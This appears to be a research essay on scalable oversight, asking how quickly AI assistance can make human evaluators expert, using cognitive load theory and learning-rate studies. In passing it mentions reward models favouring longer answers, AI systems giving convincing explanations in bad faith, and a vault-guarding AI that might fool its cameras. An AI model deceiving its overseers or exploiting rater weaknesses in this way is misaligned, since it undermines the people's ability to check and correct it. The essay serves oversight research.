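# How fast AI assistance can raise the expertise of human overseers

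## What oversight proposals ask human evaluators to learn

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. Most of its methods give the evaluator (anyone who judges AI outputs for training, testing or monitoring) help from another AI system. How well this works depends partly on whether the method requires evaluators to learn to judge work in a field they have never studied, and partly on how fast they can do so. Psychologists and education researchers have measured the speed of human learning for more than a century. AI researchers have mostly measured how accurately people judge while they have AI help, and readers can easily mistake good results of that kind for evidence of learning.

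Developers rely on human judgement because they cannot write down in advance everything they want from a system. A program can check the results of some tasks, but for much of the rest developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a language model and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Mistakes in the human choices therefore affect both models. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, notes that reward models have been found to favour longer answers. It suggests this may be partly because raters who are tired, or who cannot assess the content, assume that longer answers are better.

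Testing also requires people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) could score their AI fact-checker only because careful human raters had already labelled 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. They expect people to keep a role like this even if AI raters take over the routine work, since someone has to train and check those raters.

Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* why direct human judgement fails on harder questions. People have biases. Their capacity for computation is limited, so nobody can find the best transit system for a city just by thinking about it. They also lack domain knowledge. An evaluator may need to know both medicine and law to judge whether an injury amounts to malpractice, and some questions require more specialisms than any one person has. Of these limits, lack of knowledge is the one that teaching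 could most obviously reduce. Leaving it unaddressed is risky because a system trained on human approval might have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best". An evaluator who cannot recognise a certain kind of error may reward it as readily as the truth, and training will then produce more of it.

### The main methods

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to ...". Google DeepMind researchers call it amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also suggest overseeing a very large number of outputs.

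*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling. The developer trains a first agent on a simple task with human feedback, uses that agent to help people evaluate a more capable one, and repeats the process with increasingly capable agents. A person judging a machine-written fantasy novel, for instance, would get a plot summary, notes on the characters and a grammar check.

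*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

Rater assistance is the simplest of these methods. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes an assistant model that helps raters spot flaws in AI output, for example by writing a critique. In the Bridgers team's version, the assistant searches the web and writes a report on whether a statement is true, and then the rater decides.

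Researchers cannot yet test oversight methods on systems that surpass every expert at everything, so they use a stand-in called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In a sandwiching experiment, the model is more capable at a task than a typical person but less capable than a specialist. Non-experts use the model to reach answers without help from the specialists, who only score the results at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, because they have a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no sure way to check it.

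### Judging, showing and teaching

AI can help an evaluator in three ways, which require very different amounts of learning. It can make part of the judgement, leaving the person to accept or combine the results. It can present evidence, such as the passage containing a flaw, so that the person has something smaller and easier to judge. Or it can teach the person to judge better next time.

Recursive reward modelling relies mostly on the first. Leike and colleagues list what the helper agents would do, including "summarizing large quantities of data" and "solving sub-problems that the user has carved off", but the list does not include teaching the user. As the agents grow more capable, the user "relies more and more on the assistance of other agents". The scheme assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", much as refereeing a research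 paper is easier than writing one. This assumption is about tasks, not about how quickly people learn. Users still have the difficult work of dividing up the evaluation so that no aspect goes unexamined and judging when a helper deserves their trust.

Debate works mainly by laying out evidence. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater names the first faulty step, the other defends it, and they narrow the disagreement to a single small inference. Both accept that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are each unique, but they disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A person "with basic mathematical knowledge but no category theory can still conclude" that it is, and so can pick the winner without learning what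 a functor is.

Shah and colleagues similarly describe a legal contract of several thousand pages, in which a second AI system picks out a few faulty lines and the human does the "relatively easier task of evaluating the highlighted flaws". Their formal goal is for the feedback to be as good as the person could give if they "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and had unlimited ability to reflect, but the person does not have to reach that understanding. They also distinguish amplified oversight from simply having AI systems explain each output to people, because an AI system might give convincing explanations in bad faith.

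Debate judges need skill in weighing arguments more than knowledge of the subject. Irving and Askell suspect, though they call this only an intuition, that debate would correct biases and add reasoning power if the judge is above some threshold of ability, but would amplify the judge's weaknesses otherwise. The last remedy that Irving and colleagues offer for judges who fall short is that "it may be possible to teach people to be better judges". They also concede that "sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts that the judge cannot understand". The functor example works because the judge can follow the steps mechanically, but much human reasoning does not reduce to such steps. A debater might then have to persuade the judge that an unfamiliar way of reasoning is sound, which is close to teaching it.

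Jain and colleagues built an assistant whose output they could show to raters in pieces. It can display a verdict and a confidence score, in which case it makes part of the judgement, or only search results and quotations, in which case it provides evidence. Neither display is designed to teach raters, but the team mentions "building AI assistance that aims to teach human raters" as a possibility for future work.

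Two works do put teaching at the centre of a strategy, though both express reservations about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and may know ways of fooling the cameras that no person would think of. The developer wants to train a "reporter" that answers questions truthfully, but can grade its answers only on what people are able to tell. A reporter that just says what a person would believe would therefore get a perfect score. One strategy is to "have AI help humans improve our understanding", in the hope of "allowing human understanding of the world to keep pace with AI understanding". People who had learned some new physics this way could stage break-ins that would fool anyone who hadn't. Because they would know what had really happened, they could catch a reporter that only repeated what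 people believed before the lesson.

The Center then argues against its own strategy. Ordinary machine training may find useful knowledge with far less computation than any process that yields explanations people can follow. A model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold. If so, no reasonable amount of computation would let the assistants pass on everything the vault system has learned, and teaching alone would not be enough. This objection would hold even if people could absorb any lesson instantly. The time they need to learn is a further difficulty.

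Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want a large language model (LLM) to hold a long conversation with a person, infer what that person knows and misunderstands, and pitch its explanations just beyond what the person can manage alone. This could "help humans learn the potentially superhuman concepts of the LLMs". But they describe the approach as "less suitable for high-stakes safety situations with potentially deceptive models", where an evaluator's independent knowledge would matter most. As a partial remedy, they suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, and look for explanations that do not fit what the alterations reveal.

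### Assisted performance, retained skill and understanding

Suppose an AI system writes up a clinical trial of a new blood-pressure drug, and the evaluator who must approve or reject the analysis has no training in statistics. The trial randomly assigned 200 patients to the drug and 200 to a placebo. Sixty of the drug patients stopped taking it, mostly because it did nothing for them, and the analysis leaves them out. This is a serious fault because random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, and removing patients who did badly from one group makes the drug look better than it is.

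An evaluator's correct rejection of a flawed trial analysis does not show what the evaluator has learned, because different kinds of AI assistance may lead to the same rejection. One assistant might say that the analysis is unsound. Another might show the evaluator the sentence in the trial plan that says every patient will be counted, alongside the table that counts only 140 of the 200. A third might explain why random assignment matters and give the evaluator other trials to practise on.

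Assisted performance is how accurately a person judges with AI help, such as the share of fifty analyses an evaluator gets right while using the assistant. Retained skill is how accurately the same person judges new items later, without the help. To measure how much of that skill is new, researchers also need an unaided score from before the help began. If the evaluator scored 55% at first, 80% with the assistant, and 58% alone a month later, the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points during use, and the lasting gain was three points.

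Understanding is harder to identify. An evaluator who remembers to compare the number of patients at the start with the number at the end might catch every fault of this type without knowing why it is a fault. Someone who understands can say which way the missing patients distort the result. They can also recognise the problem when the numbers match, for example because the analyst kept all 200 patients but filled in the missing readings with the average of those who stayed. A test of understanding therefore has to include problems that look different from the practice ones.

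Researchers disagree about whether evaluators need to understand what they oversee. If the assistant is always available and honest, it might be enough for evaluators to perform well with its help. If the assistant sometimes errs, evaluators' own skill helps guard against over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when they would have judged better without it. Bridgers points out that an average can hide over-reliance, because raters may do better overall with an assistant but worse than they would alone on the items it gets wrong.

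An experiment can also measure assisted performance without showing much about retained skill. Bowman and colleagues had each participant answer 100 questions with an assistant and then a separate 100 without it, showing the correct answer after each question. The questions were so varied that the team did not expect this feedback to teach "any reusable information about the material". Any skill carried over would have raised the unaided scores and made the assistant look less useful than it was. That order suits a study of assistance, but a study of learning would need unaided tests before and after the assisted work, with a delay before the second test.

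### Effect size

Education researchers usually report the benefit of a teaching method as an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread around their average:

effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ SD

Suppose students in an ordinary statistics course average 60 points on the final exam, with a standard deviation (SD) of 10, and similar students with a tutor average 66.6. The effect size is 6.6 ÷ 10, or 0.66 SD. If scores follow a normal curve, about 75% of the ordinary group score below 66.6, so the tutor moves a median student from the 50th to about the 75th percentile of the ordinary course. An effect of 0.2 SD would move that student to the 58th percentile, and an effect of 1 SD to the 84th.

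An effect size compares two ways of teaching, but doesn't measure how much anyone learned in total. If both groups could score 20 points before the course, the ordinary teaching added 40 points and the tutor added 46.6, about a sixth more. If both could score 55, the ordinary teaching added 5 points and the tutor added 11.6, more than twice as much. The effect size is 0.66 SD in both cases. The percentile is also relative, because it ranks students against others on the same course. A student at the 75th percentile of a beginners' course may be far less skilled than a working statistician. Converting an effect size into a speed of learning also requires the starting scores and the hours that each group studied.

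## How working memory and prior knowledge limit the speed of learning

Cognitive load theory is meant to explain why some material is hard to learn even when it is taught well. Working memory holds the few items a person can keep in mind and combine at once. Long-term memory can hold vastly more, and it contains schemas, organised patterns that let a person handle many elements as one. According to the theory, people become skilled in a subject mainly by building schemas, and new material has to pass through working memory before it can become part of one.

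The educational psychologist John Sweller published the first full description of cognitive load theory in 1988. He traces it in *Story of a Research Program* to an earlier experiment with number puzzles. His students could use only two moves, and he had chosen the numbers so that alternating the moves was the only solution. Nearly all the students solved the puzzles but very few discovered the rule, so their correct answers were poor evidence of learning.

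Sweller's explanation was that solving a problem can take up the working memory needed to learn from it. Novices often work backwards from the goal, repeatedly looking for a move that narrows the gap between where they are and where they want to be. This often solves the problem, but Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) explain that the search leaves novices unable to attend to the earlier states of the problem and the moves that went with them. They therefore have little chance of noticing a pattern they could reuse.

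### A limit of about four chunks

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed later experiments and put the limit at three to five chunks, or about four on average. A chunk is a group of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to whatever else the person has in mind. Cowan's example is the letter series "fbicbsibmirs". A reader who already knows the acronyms FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, and notices them in the series, has four chunks to remember instead of twelve letters.

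Experimenters see this limit clearly only when they stop people from grouping or rehearsing the items, for example by making them keep repeating a word. In ordinary work, people can regroup the material, look back at the page and draw on long-term memory, so an evaluator can cope with documents with far more than four ideas. But Cowan excludes tasks in which people must process items while storing them, because the processing may itself take up space. People struggle even to compare each item in a series with the one three places earlier. Judging an argument also requires people to store and process information at once, so it may leave room for fewer than four chunks.

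Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that memories fade with time rather than run out of space, that different kinds of material have separate limits, and that short-term memory is not a separate faculty. Under most of these views, people would still struggle to combine a lot of unfamiliar material at once, which is the claim cognitive load theory relies on.

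### What chess masters remember

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) compared a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and then rebuilt it from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. With randomly placed pieces, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

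The researchers timed the players to find out how they grouped the pieces. When a player put down two pieces less than two seconds apart, the pieces were usually related in several ways. They might both belong to a chain of pawns, or be neighbours of the same colour with one defending the other. Longer pauses tended to separate pieces with fewer connections. Chase and Simon concluded that players recall one chunk at a time. They suggested that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve its contents from long-term memory.

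One player at each level is a tiny sample, and later research has corrected some details. Across many experiments, stronger players remember random positions somewhat better than weaker ones, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, a later paper on chess memory, reports that masters can recall several boards shown one after another, and that distracting tasks disturb their memory relatively little. Both findings are hard to explain if masters keep everything in short-term memory, which holds only a few items, so they probably move some of it into long-term memory within seconds. These corrections don't change the main conclusion that masters remember more because they have stored a great many chess patterns, usually estimated at about 50,000.

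### What an AI explainer can and cannot remove

People can learn some material one item at a time. A new evaluator can learn what a placebo is without knowing what a confidence interval is. Other material makes sense only when they hold several items in mind together, a property that Sweller and his colleagues call element interactivity. To find the fault in the blood-pressure trial described earlier, the evaluator has to combine four simple facts, none of which is enough on its own: that patients were randomly assigned, why some stopped taking the drug, that the analysis left those patients out, and that the placebo group kept its patients who did not improve.

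Intrinsic load is the demand that these interacting elements make on a learner. It depends on the person as well as the material, since a statistician may recognise all four facts as one familiar mistake. Extraneous load is the demand created by poor presentation or an unhelpful way of working, such as Sweller's students' search for the next move. Because the two add together, the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* advises teachers to prevent extraneous load, so that learners have as much working memory as possible for the subject.

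An AI explainer can remove much of the extraneous load. It can find the relevant sentence in a 300-page trial plan and place it beside the table it contradicts. It can define a symbol where it occurs, put labels on a diagram instead of in a separate key, and fill in a step the author skipped. It can also tailor this help to each reader. An evaluator who would have spent an afternoon searching might understand the point in minutes.

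Intrinsic load is harder to reduce. The explainer could leave out some of the interacting elements, but then the evaluator would not understand the whole point. It could introduce them separately, which spreads the work over time, but the evaluator would still have to combine them later. Notes and screens let people look up items they have forgotten, but to see how four facts affect one another, the evaluator still has to think about them together. The lasting solution is for the evaluator to learn a schema that combines the four facts into one.

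### A twelve-step argument

Suppose the blood-pressure drug causes headaches and the placebo does not, and an AI system argues that the drug may be useless even though the trial appears to favour it. The argument has twelve steps, which a statistician could recognise as three familiar patterns.

| Pattern the statistician recognises | Steps the novice has to follow |
|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | 1. The trial admitted people whose blood pressure was high on one particular day. 2. Blood pressure varies from day to day. 3. Some of these people were having an unusually high day. 4. Their later readings will tend to be lower, whatever they take. |
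| Selective dropout | 5. Some patients' readings will not fall. 6. Those on the drug have headaches and no visible benefit, so many of them stop taking it. 7. The analysis leaves out the patients who stop. 8. The drug patients who remain are disproportionately people whose readings happened to fall. |
| A control group that no longer matches | 9. Readings in the placebo group also fall by chance. 10. Comparing the two groups would normally cancel out this effect. 11. Placebo patients who see no benefit have no headaches to drive them away, so they stay in the analysis. 12. The placebo group's average fall is therefore smaller, and a useless drug appears to work. |

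A novice can read the steps one by one and agree with each. It is harder to answer the obvious objection that chance should affect both groups equally and so cannot explain the difference between them. To do so, the novice has to combine at least steps 4, 7, 9, 10 and 11, which is more than four items even without counting the objection itself. A novice who loses track of step 11 may wrongly accept the objection.

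The statistician has three patterns in mind and enough room left to consider the objection. They know that regression to the mean usually cancels out between groups, so they check whether something has made the groups unequal and find that selective dropout has. The numbers are only illustrative. Cowan notes that few researchers have measured chunks directly, and a real statistician might divide the argument differently.

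An AI explainer could arrange the argument in a table like this one and name the patterns, but the names alone would not help a novice much. Only someone who has already stored steps 1 to 4 together will recall them from the phrase "regression to the mean". For anyone else, the phrase is one more thing to remember. Breaking the argument into single steps, as AI debaters might do for a human judge, helps when one step is false. It helps less when every step is true and the judge has to decide whether the steps together support the conclusion, unless the debaters can break that question into small steps too.

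### Worked examples and the expertise reversal effect

If searching for a solution uses up the capacity needed for learning, novices should learn more when a teacher shows them the solution. Researchers test this by giving some learners worked examples, which set out a problem, each step and the answer, while others solve the same problems themselves. Both groups then take a test, and the first group's advantage is called the worked-example effect.

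*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri et al., 2023) combined 55 studies, from elementary school to university, and found that worked examples improved performance by an average of 0.48 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 68th percentile of the comparison group. Correct examples worked better than incorrect ones or a mixture of the two. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 42 papers that compared flawed examples with correct ones or with problem-solving, and found that flawed examples had an average benefit of only 0.136 SD. Evaluators may therefore not learn especially well from flawed examples, even though they spend much of their time looking for mistakes.

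The benefit of worked examples also depends on what the learner already knows. In the expertise reversal effect, help that aids novices becomes useless or harmful for people with more knowledge. The usual explanation is that more knowledgeable learners must spend working memory on steps they do not need and on fitting those steps to the schemas they already have. The Chartered College of Teaching points out that "expertise" here means narrow knowledge of the task, not mastery of a profession, so a trainee could outgrow a particular kind of help long before becoming an expert.

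An experiment on statistics suggests how soon that can happen. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, analysed data from 115 university students who spent 45 minutes on six problems about choosing a statistical method. About half received worked solutions showing the variables, the choice of analysis and its assumptions, while the rest received only the problems. The estimated advantage of worked examples was 1.42 points for students who had scored about 1.6 out of 26 beforehand, 0.50 points for those who had scored 4.3, and −0.41 points for those who had scored 7.0.

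Only the first of these three estimates differed significantly from zero, so the experiment supports a shrinking benefit but does not establish a reversal. Even the highest of the three starting scores was barely a quarter of the available points. Worked examples therefore seem to have lost most of their advantage while students still had much to learn.

The pattern may differ in fields with less fixed procedures. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites research on legal and clinical cases in which both novices and advanced learners benefited from examples, possibly because such skills take longer to acquire. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites a study of mathematical argumentation in which students with more prior knowledge gained most. Much of what evaluators judge resembles a legal case or an argument more than an algebra exercise, so developers should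 not assume that experienced evaluators won't benefit from examples.

The evidence so far is also mixed on whether a tutor, including an AI tutor, should ask learners to explain the examples to themselves. In the analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, examples with such prompts produced smaller benefits than examples without them. Bichler and colleagues prompted all their students and found that worked examples helped the less knowledgeable ones partly by improving their explanations. An earlier study with 74 students found no sign of this.

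### Objections to the theory

Critics complain that nobody can measure cognitive load well. Researchers usually ask learners to rate their own mental effort, but a single rating does not separate effort caused by the subject from effort caused by a bad explanation. Some questionnaires ask about the two separately, although a novice may be unable to tell them apart. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory work in which sensors estimated load with more than 90% accuracy, but an estimate of total load would not show where the load came from.

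Poor measurement makes it easier to explain any result after the fact. If learners do badly, a researcher can say that the lesson imposed too much extraneous load. In 1998 Sweller and his colleagues made this problem worse by adding a third kind of load, germane load, for effort that helps learning. Researchers could then call hard work germane if it led to learning and extraneous if it didn't, without measuring either load. The expertise reversal effect has a similar weakness. *The influence of the order and congruency* notes that the effect's original formulation did not specify how expertise would change the effects of different teaching methods.

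Since worked examples are supposed to save working memory, researchers expected them to be especially useful to people who have less of it. In the data that Bichler and colleagues analysed, the estimated advantage of worked examples was instead larger for students with high capacity (1.32 points) than for those with low capacity (0.25 points), though the difference was not statistically significant. Two earlier analyses had not supported the prediction either. Researchers have suggested explanations that might be true, but only after the prediction failed: learners may make up for low capacity by using notes, worked examples may be unable to compensate for it, or complex lessons may overload everyone.

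Defenders of cognitive load theory reply that researchers can count the interacting elements in a lesson before teaching it, and so predict which lessons will overload novices without asking anyone to rate their effort. Sweller and his colleagues also later stopped treating germane load as a separate source of load, and used the term for working memory devoted to the intrinsic difficulty of the material. This change removes some of researchers' freedom to relabel results. However, the count still depends on what each learner knows, because the same twelve steps can be twelve elements for one person and three for another. Researchers would have to test learners for the relevant schemas in advance to make a strict prediction.

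The worked-example effect is a difference in test scores between groups that learned in different ways, so it doesn't depend on how this argument ends and would remain even if the theory's explanation for it were wrong. The theory's prediction that beginners in a structured subject will learn more from worked solutions is better supported than its predictions about how a particular experienced evaluator will respond.

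### What the theory predicts for evaluators

According to the theory, new evaluators should learn more by starting with worked judgements that show how an experienced evaluator found a fault, and then taking over more of the steps as they improve. If a developer instead gave them difficult AI outputs and told them which verdicts were right, they might, like Sweller's students, find ways to get the answers without learning the rule. The developer would also have to keep checking what each evaluator knew, since help that is useful in the first week may be a distraction later. This could be one reason why, in one experiment, AI assistance stopped helping raters who had practised.

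Skill should transfer only to problems where the same schemas apply. An evaluator who recognises selective dropout in a drug trial may also spot it in a study of job training, but this ability will not help with a shipping contract. The random chess positions suggest that if an AI system solves a problem by methods no person has used, even an expert may find few familiar patterns in its work and may have to read it much as a novice would. This is an untested analogy, but it concerns the systems that scalable oversight is meant for.

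Schemas may also have a drawback. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) describes studies in which medical students sometimes remembered specific cases better than experienced practitioners did. One plausible reason is that practitioners remember the general pattern and forget the details. An evaluator who did the same could miss an unusual detail in an otherwise familiar piece of work.

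None of this gives a rate of learning. Cognitive load theory describes a limit on how much new material a person can combine at one moment, but it doesn't specify how much practice turns that material into a lasting schema, or how many schemas a field requires. Chase and Simon estimated that a player needs about two seconds to recognise a chunk and store its label, but that estimate applies to patterns the player has already learned. If a chess master's 50,000 patterns had taken six minutes each to learn, the total would be 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. At an hour each, it would be 25 years. The theory is compatible with both figures, and only records of how much practice people need for each skill can narrow the range.

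## What practice records show about learning rates and time to expertise

Online teaching systems log every answer, so researchers can count how many attempts learners need before they get a skill right. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 27 sets of these logs, with 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 learners. The courses covered mathematics, science and languages, from late elementary school to college.

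The researchers counted practice separately for each knowledge component, a single fact, rule or skill that a person can learn on its own. For example, a student who works from left to right will get the multiplication in "2 × 8 − 30" right, but "30 − 2 × 8" also requires knowing that multiplication comes first, so even multiplication in these two expressions may count as two components. The researchers compared different ways of dividing each course into components and generally kept the one that best predicted students' answers. Each task that uses a component counts as one practice opportunity. An answer counts as correct only if the student gets it right on the first try without a hint. After a mistake, the student gets immediate feedback and can ask for an explanation.

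### The practice model

The researchers measured progress in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Accuracy of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and accuracy of 80% to ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.386. A learner can keep gaining log-odds in equal steps without ever passing 100%. The model assumes that practice works this way:

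log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + rate × practice opportunities so far

The starting level and the rate each have three parts: an average for everyone, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the component. For student *i* working on component *k* after *T* opportunities, the full formula is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

The median starting level was 0.638, or about 65% correct. Students had usually attended a lecture or done some reading by then, so explanation alone had left them wrong about a third of the time. The median rate was 0.09 per opportunity. One opportunity therefore takes a typical student from 0.638 to 0.728, a gain of about two percentage points (the published figure is 2.5). The team defined mastery as 80% correct, and the medians imply that reaching it takes:

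(1.386 − 0.638) ÷ 0.09 = 8.3 opportunities

The answer is 8.5 if the starting accuracy is rounded to 65%. Koedinger and colleagues report 7.24 because they did the calculation for each dataset and took the median. The mean was 12.27, so some courses required much more practice than the median.

An 80% standard is low for an evaluator, though it may suit a course. Suppose that judging a clinical trial requires four components, and that an evaluator gets each right 80% of the time, independently. The evaluator will then get all four right only 41% of the time. Getting all four right 80% of the time would require about 95% accuracy on each component, which at the same learning rate takes about 25 practice opportunities instead of eight.

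### Do people learn at the same speed?

Koedinger and colleagues were most surprised by how little students' learning rates differed. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge began at 55% correct and needed about 13 opportunities to reach mastery, while a student at the 75th percentile began at 75% and needed about four. When the team ranked students by learning rate instead, the slower student needed about eight opportunities and the faster one about seven. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger says that people with fewer past opportunities "will make just as much progress as anyone else" if they persist. If so, developers could train a wide range of people as evaluators and would gain little by searching for fast learners.

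Staff at two education companies later found the same pattern among their own users. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, studied more than 15,000 school students who used MATHia, their employer Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutoring system. Students' learning rates again varied much less than their starting levels. But the average rates on the six topics ranged from 0.16 to 0.48, well above 0.09.

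In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) studied 7,161 users of Campus AI, an app that uses language models to extract components from a student's own course materials and write exercises on them. A developer would need a similar tool to train evaluators in a field with no ready-made course. The median user reached 80% in 7.22 opportunities. This almost exactly matches the 2023 figure, but partly by coincidence, because these users started higher, at about 71%, and improved more slowly, at 0.066 per opportunity. They had also chosen to study and kept at it, since the team dropped any component that a user had practised fewer than five times.

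Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to the finding in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. They obtained 26 of the original 27 datasets, reproduced the published results, and then changed which answers they included in the model. Some students had practised a component a few times and others several hundred times. In one dataset, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the answers. People improve fastest at the beginning, so a straight line fitted to 300 attempts is likely to be flatter than one fitted to the first five.

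In the 20 datasets where Lee and colleagues could restrict the analysis to the first ten attempts at each component, doing so raised the estimated spread in students' learning rates by a median of 118%. The spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. They do not conclude that students differ this much, since the shorter sequences are no more representative than the longer ones. But the small spread that Koedinger and colleagues reported depends on the mix of long and short sequences in their data. The replications on MATHia and Campus AI used much the same method, so they cannot settle how much learning rates vary.

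Justin Skycak, who taught an accelerated mathematics programme in Pasadena, makes a different objection in *Critique of Paper*. The model uses a student's accuracy after the lecture as the starting level, so it counts anything a quick student learns from the lecture as prior knowledge. Two students could know equally little before a lecture and have accuracies of 75% and 55% after it. The first would then need three or four exercises and the second 13, yet the model would give them nearly the same learning rate. Skycak describes one boy who did about 400 calculus problems and got the top mark in an exam, while Skycak's regular pupils did about 4,000 for the same exam and averaged 3.6 out of 5. One exceptional pupil is weak evidence of how much learning rates typically vary, but the objection is still sound, because the model measures how fast people learn from exercises and evaluators also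 have to learn from explanations.

Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, found that college students who knew more chemistry at the start also learned it slightly faster, perhaps because they were relearning things they had met at school. The difference was only about one practice opportunity in 17.

This dispute casts less doubt on the average learning rate than on the claim that all learners share it, but the average should be given as a range. The table shows how many practice opportunities each estimate implies for a learner who starts at 65%.

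| Practice records | Average rate, in log-odds per opportunity | Opportunities from 65% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Koedinger and colleagues, 27 datasets | 0.09 | 8 |
| Lee and colleagues, first ten attempts only | 0.126 | 6 |
| Simpson and colleagues, six MATHia topics | 0.16 to 0.48 | 2 to 5 |
| Beauchesne and colleagues, Campus AI | 0.066 | 11 |
| Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues, college chemistry | 0.06 to 0.10 | 8 to 12 |

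People therefore seem to need between two and a dozen attempts at a typical component after someone has explained it to them, but individual components vary far more than that. In the 2023 data, learning rates varied about seven times as much between components as between students. Beauchesne and colleagues found that users learned rules and procedures a little more slowly than facts and categories, which is a disadvantage for evaluators because they mostly need rules.

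All of these analyses show large differences in starting knowledge, so a developer who recruits evaluators with a background in the field can save perhaps nine practice opportunities per component, whichever view of learning rates is correct.

### Slower gains with more practice

The figure of 25 opportunities for 95% accuracy assumed that learners keep gaining 0.09 log-odds each time. Psychologists have long thought that gains shrink with practice. Newell and Rosenbloom proposed the best-known version, the power law of practice, in 1981. *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives it as:

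error rate = a × X^(−b)

Here X is the number of attempts, *a* reflects the difficulty of the skill and *b* the speed of learning. If *b* is 0.5, a learner has to make four times as many attempts to halve the error rate. Someone who is wrong 40% of the time after one attempt will be wrong 20% of the time after four, 10% after 16 and 5% after 64. In the log-odds model, with a gain of 0.09 in log-odds per attempt, going from 40% to 5% would take only 28 further attempts.

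The power law may underestimate how fast individuals improve. Heathcote and two colleagues argued in 2000 that each person's curve is usually closer to an exponential, in which every attempt removes the same share of the remaining error. Averaging the curves of fast and slow learners produces one that looks like a power law. This argument favours the log-odds model, which behaves almost like an exponential once accuracy is high.

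Actual records still show a marked slowdown. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* describes exercises on musical pitch in Chinese classrooms, where average accuracy rose from 65.6% on the first attempt to 70.4% on the fifth, but only to 72.7% on the thirtieth. Lee and colleagues fitted nine datasets separately for short and long practice sequences, and in four of them the average learning rate in sequences of more than ten attempts was close to zero. Some students in those sequences had probably mastered the component already, while others were stuck and not helped by more of the same practice. An evaluator who needs to be right 95% of the time will therefore probably need more than 25 attempts at many components, and a different explanation of some of them.

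### From single components to expertise

Time to expertise depends as much on the number of components in a field as on the learning rate. The chemistry course contained about 250 components. Over a semester, a student with weaker preparation worked through roughly 1,300 practice opportunities and a better-prepared one nearly 1,600. At 17 opportunities for each component, the weaker student would have needed more than 4,000. Students practised each component two to six times on average, and they practised the components that needed the most mathematics least often. Many students probably finished this introductory course well short of 80% on its harder parts, although they also had lectures and tests that the logs did not record.

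Experts know far more than one introductory course contains. Learning a chess master's 50,000 patterns would take about 5,800 hours if each pattern took seven one-minute attempts, which is close to the lower of the two earlier totals. This gives only a rough scale, because a chess pattern is a different kind of thing from a component in an algebra course.

It is at least in the same range as the best-known estimate from studies of experts. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues compared violinists of different skill levels. They argued that differences in expert performance come largely from deliberate practice, meaning training that a teacher designs to improve a particular aspect of performance, with feedback and repetition. Ericsson estimated that high-level expertise takes about 10,000 hours of this practice, and said he knew of no substantial exceptions.

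Other psychologists doubt that practice explains so much. They usually correlate people's accumulated practice with their performance, then square the correlation to get the share of the variation in performance that practice accounts for. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, which revisits the violin study, puts the original correlation at 0.70, or about half the variation. An earlier meta-analysis of music studies found an average correlation of 0.48, or just under a quarter. In *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014) corrected for unreliable measurements and found that practice accounted for about a third of the variation in both music and chess.

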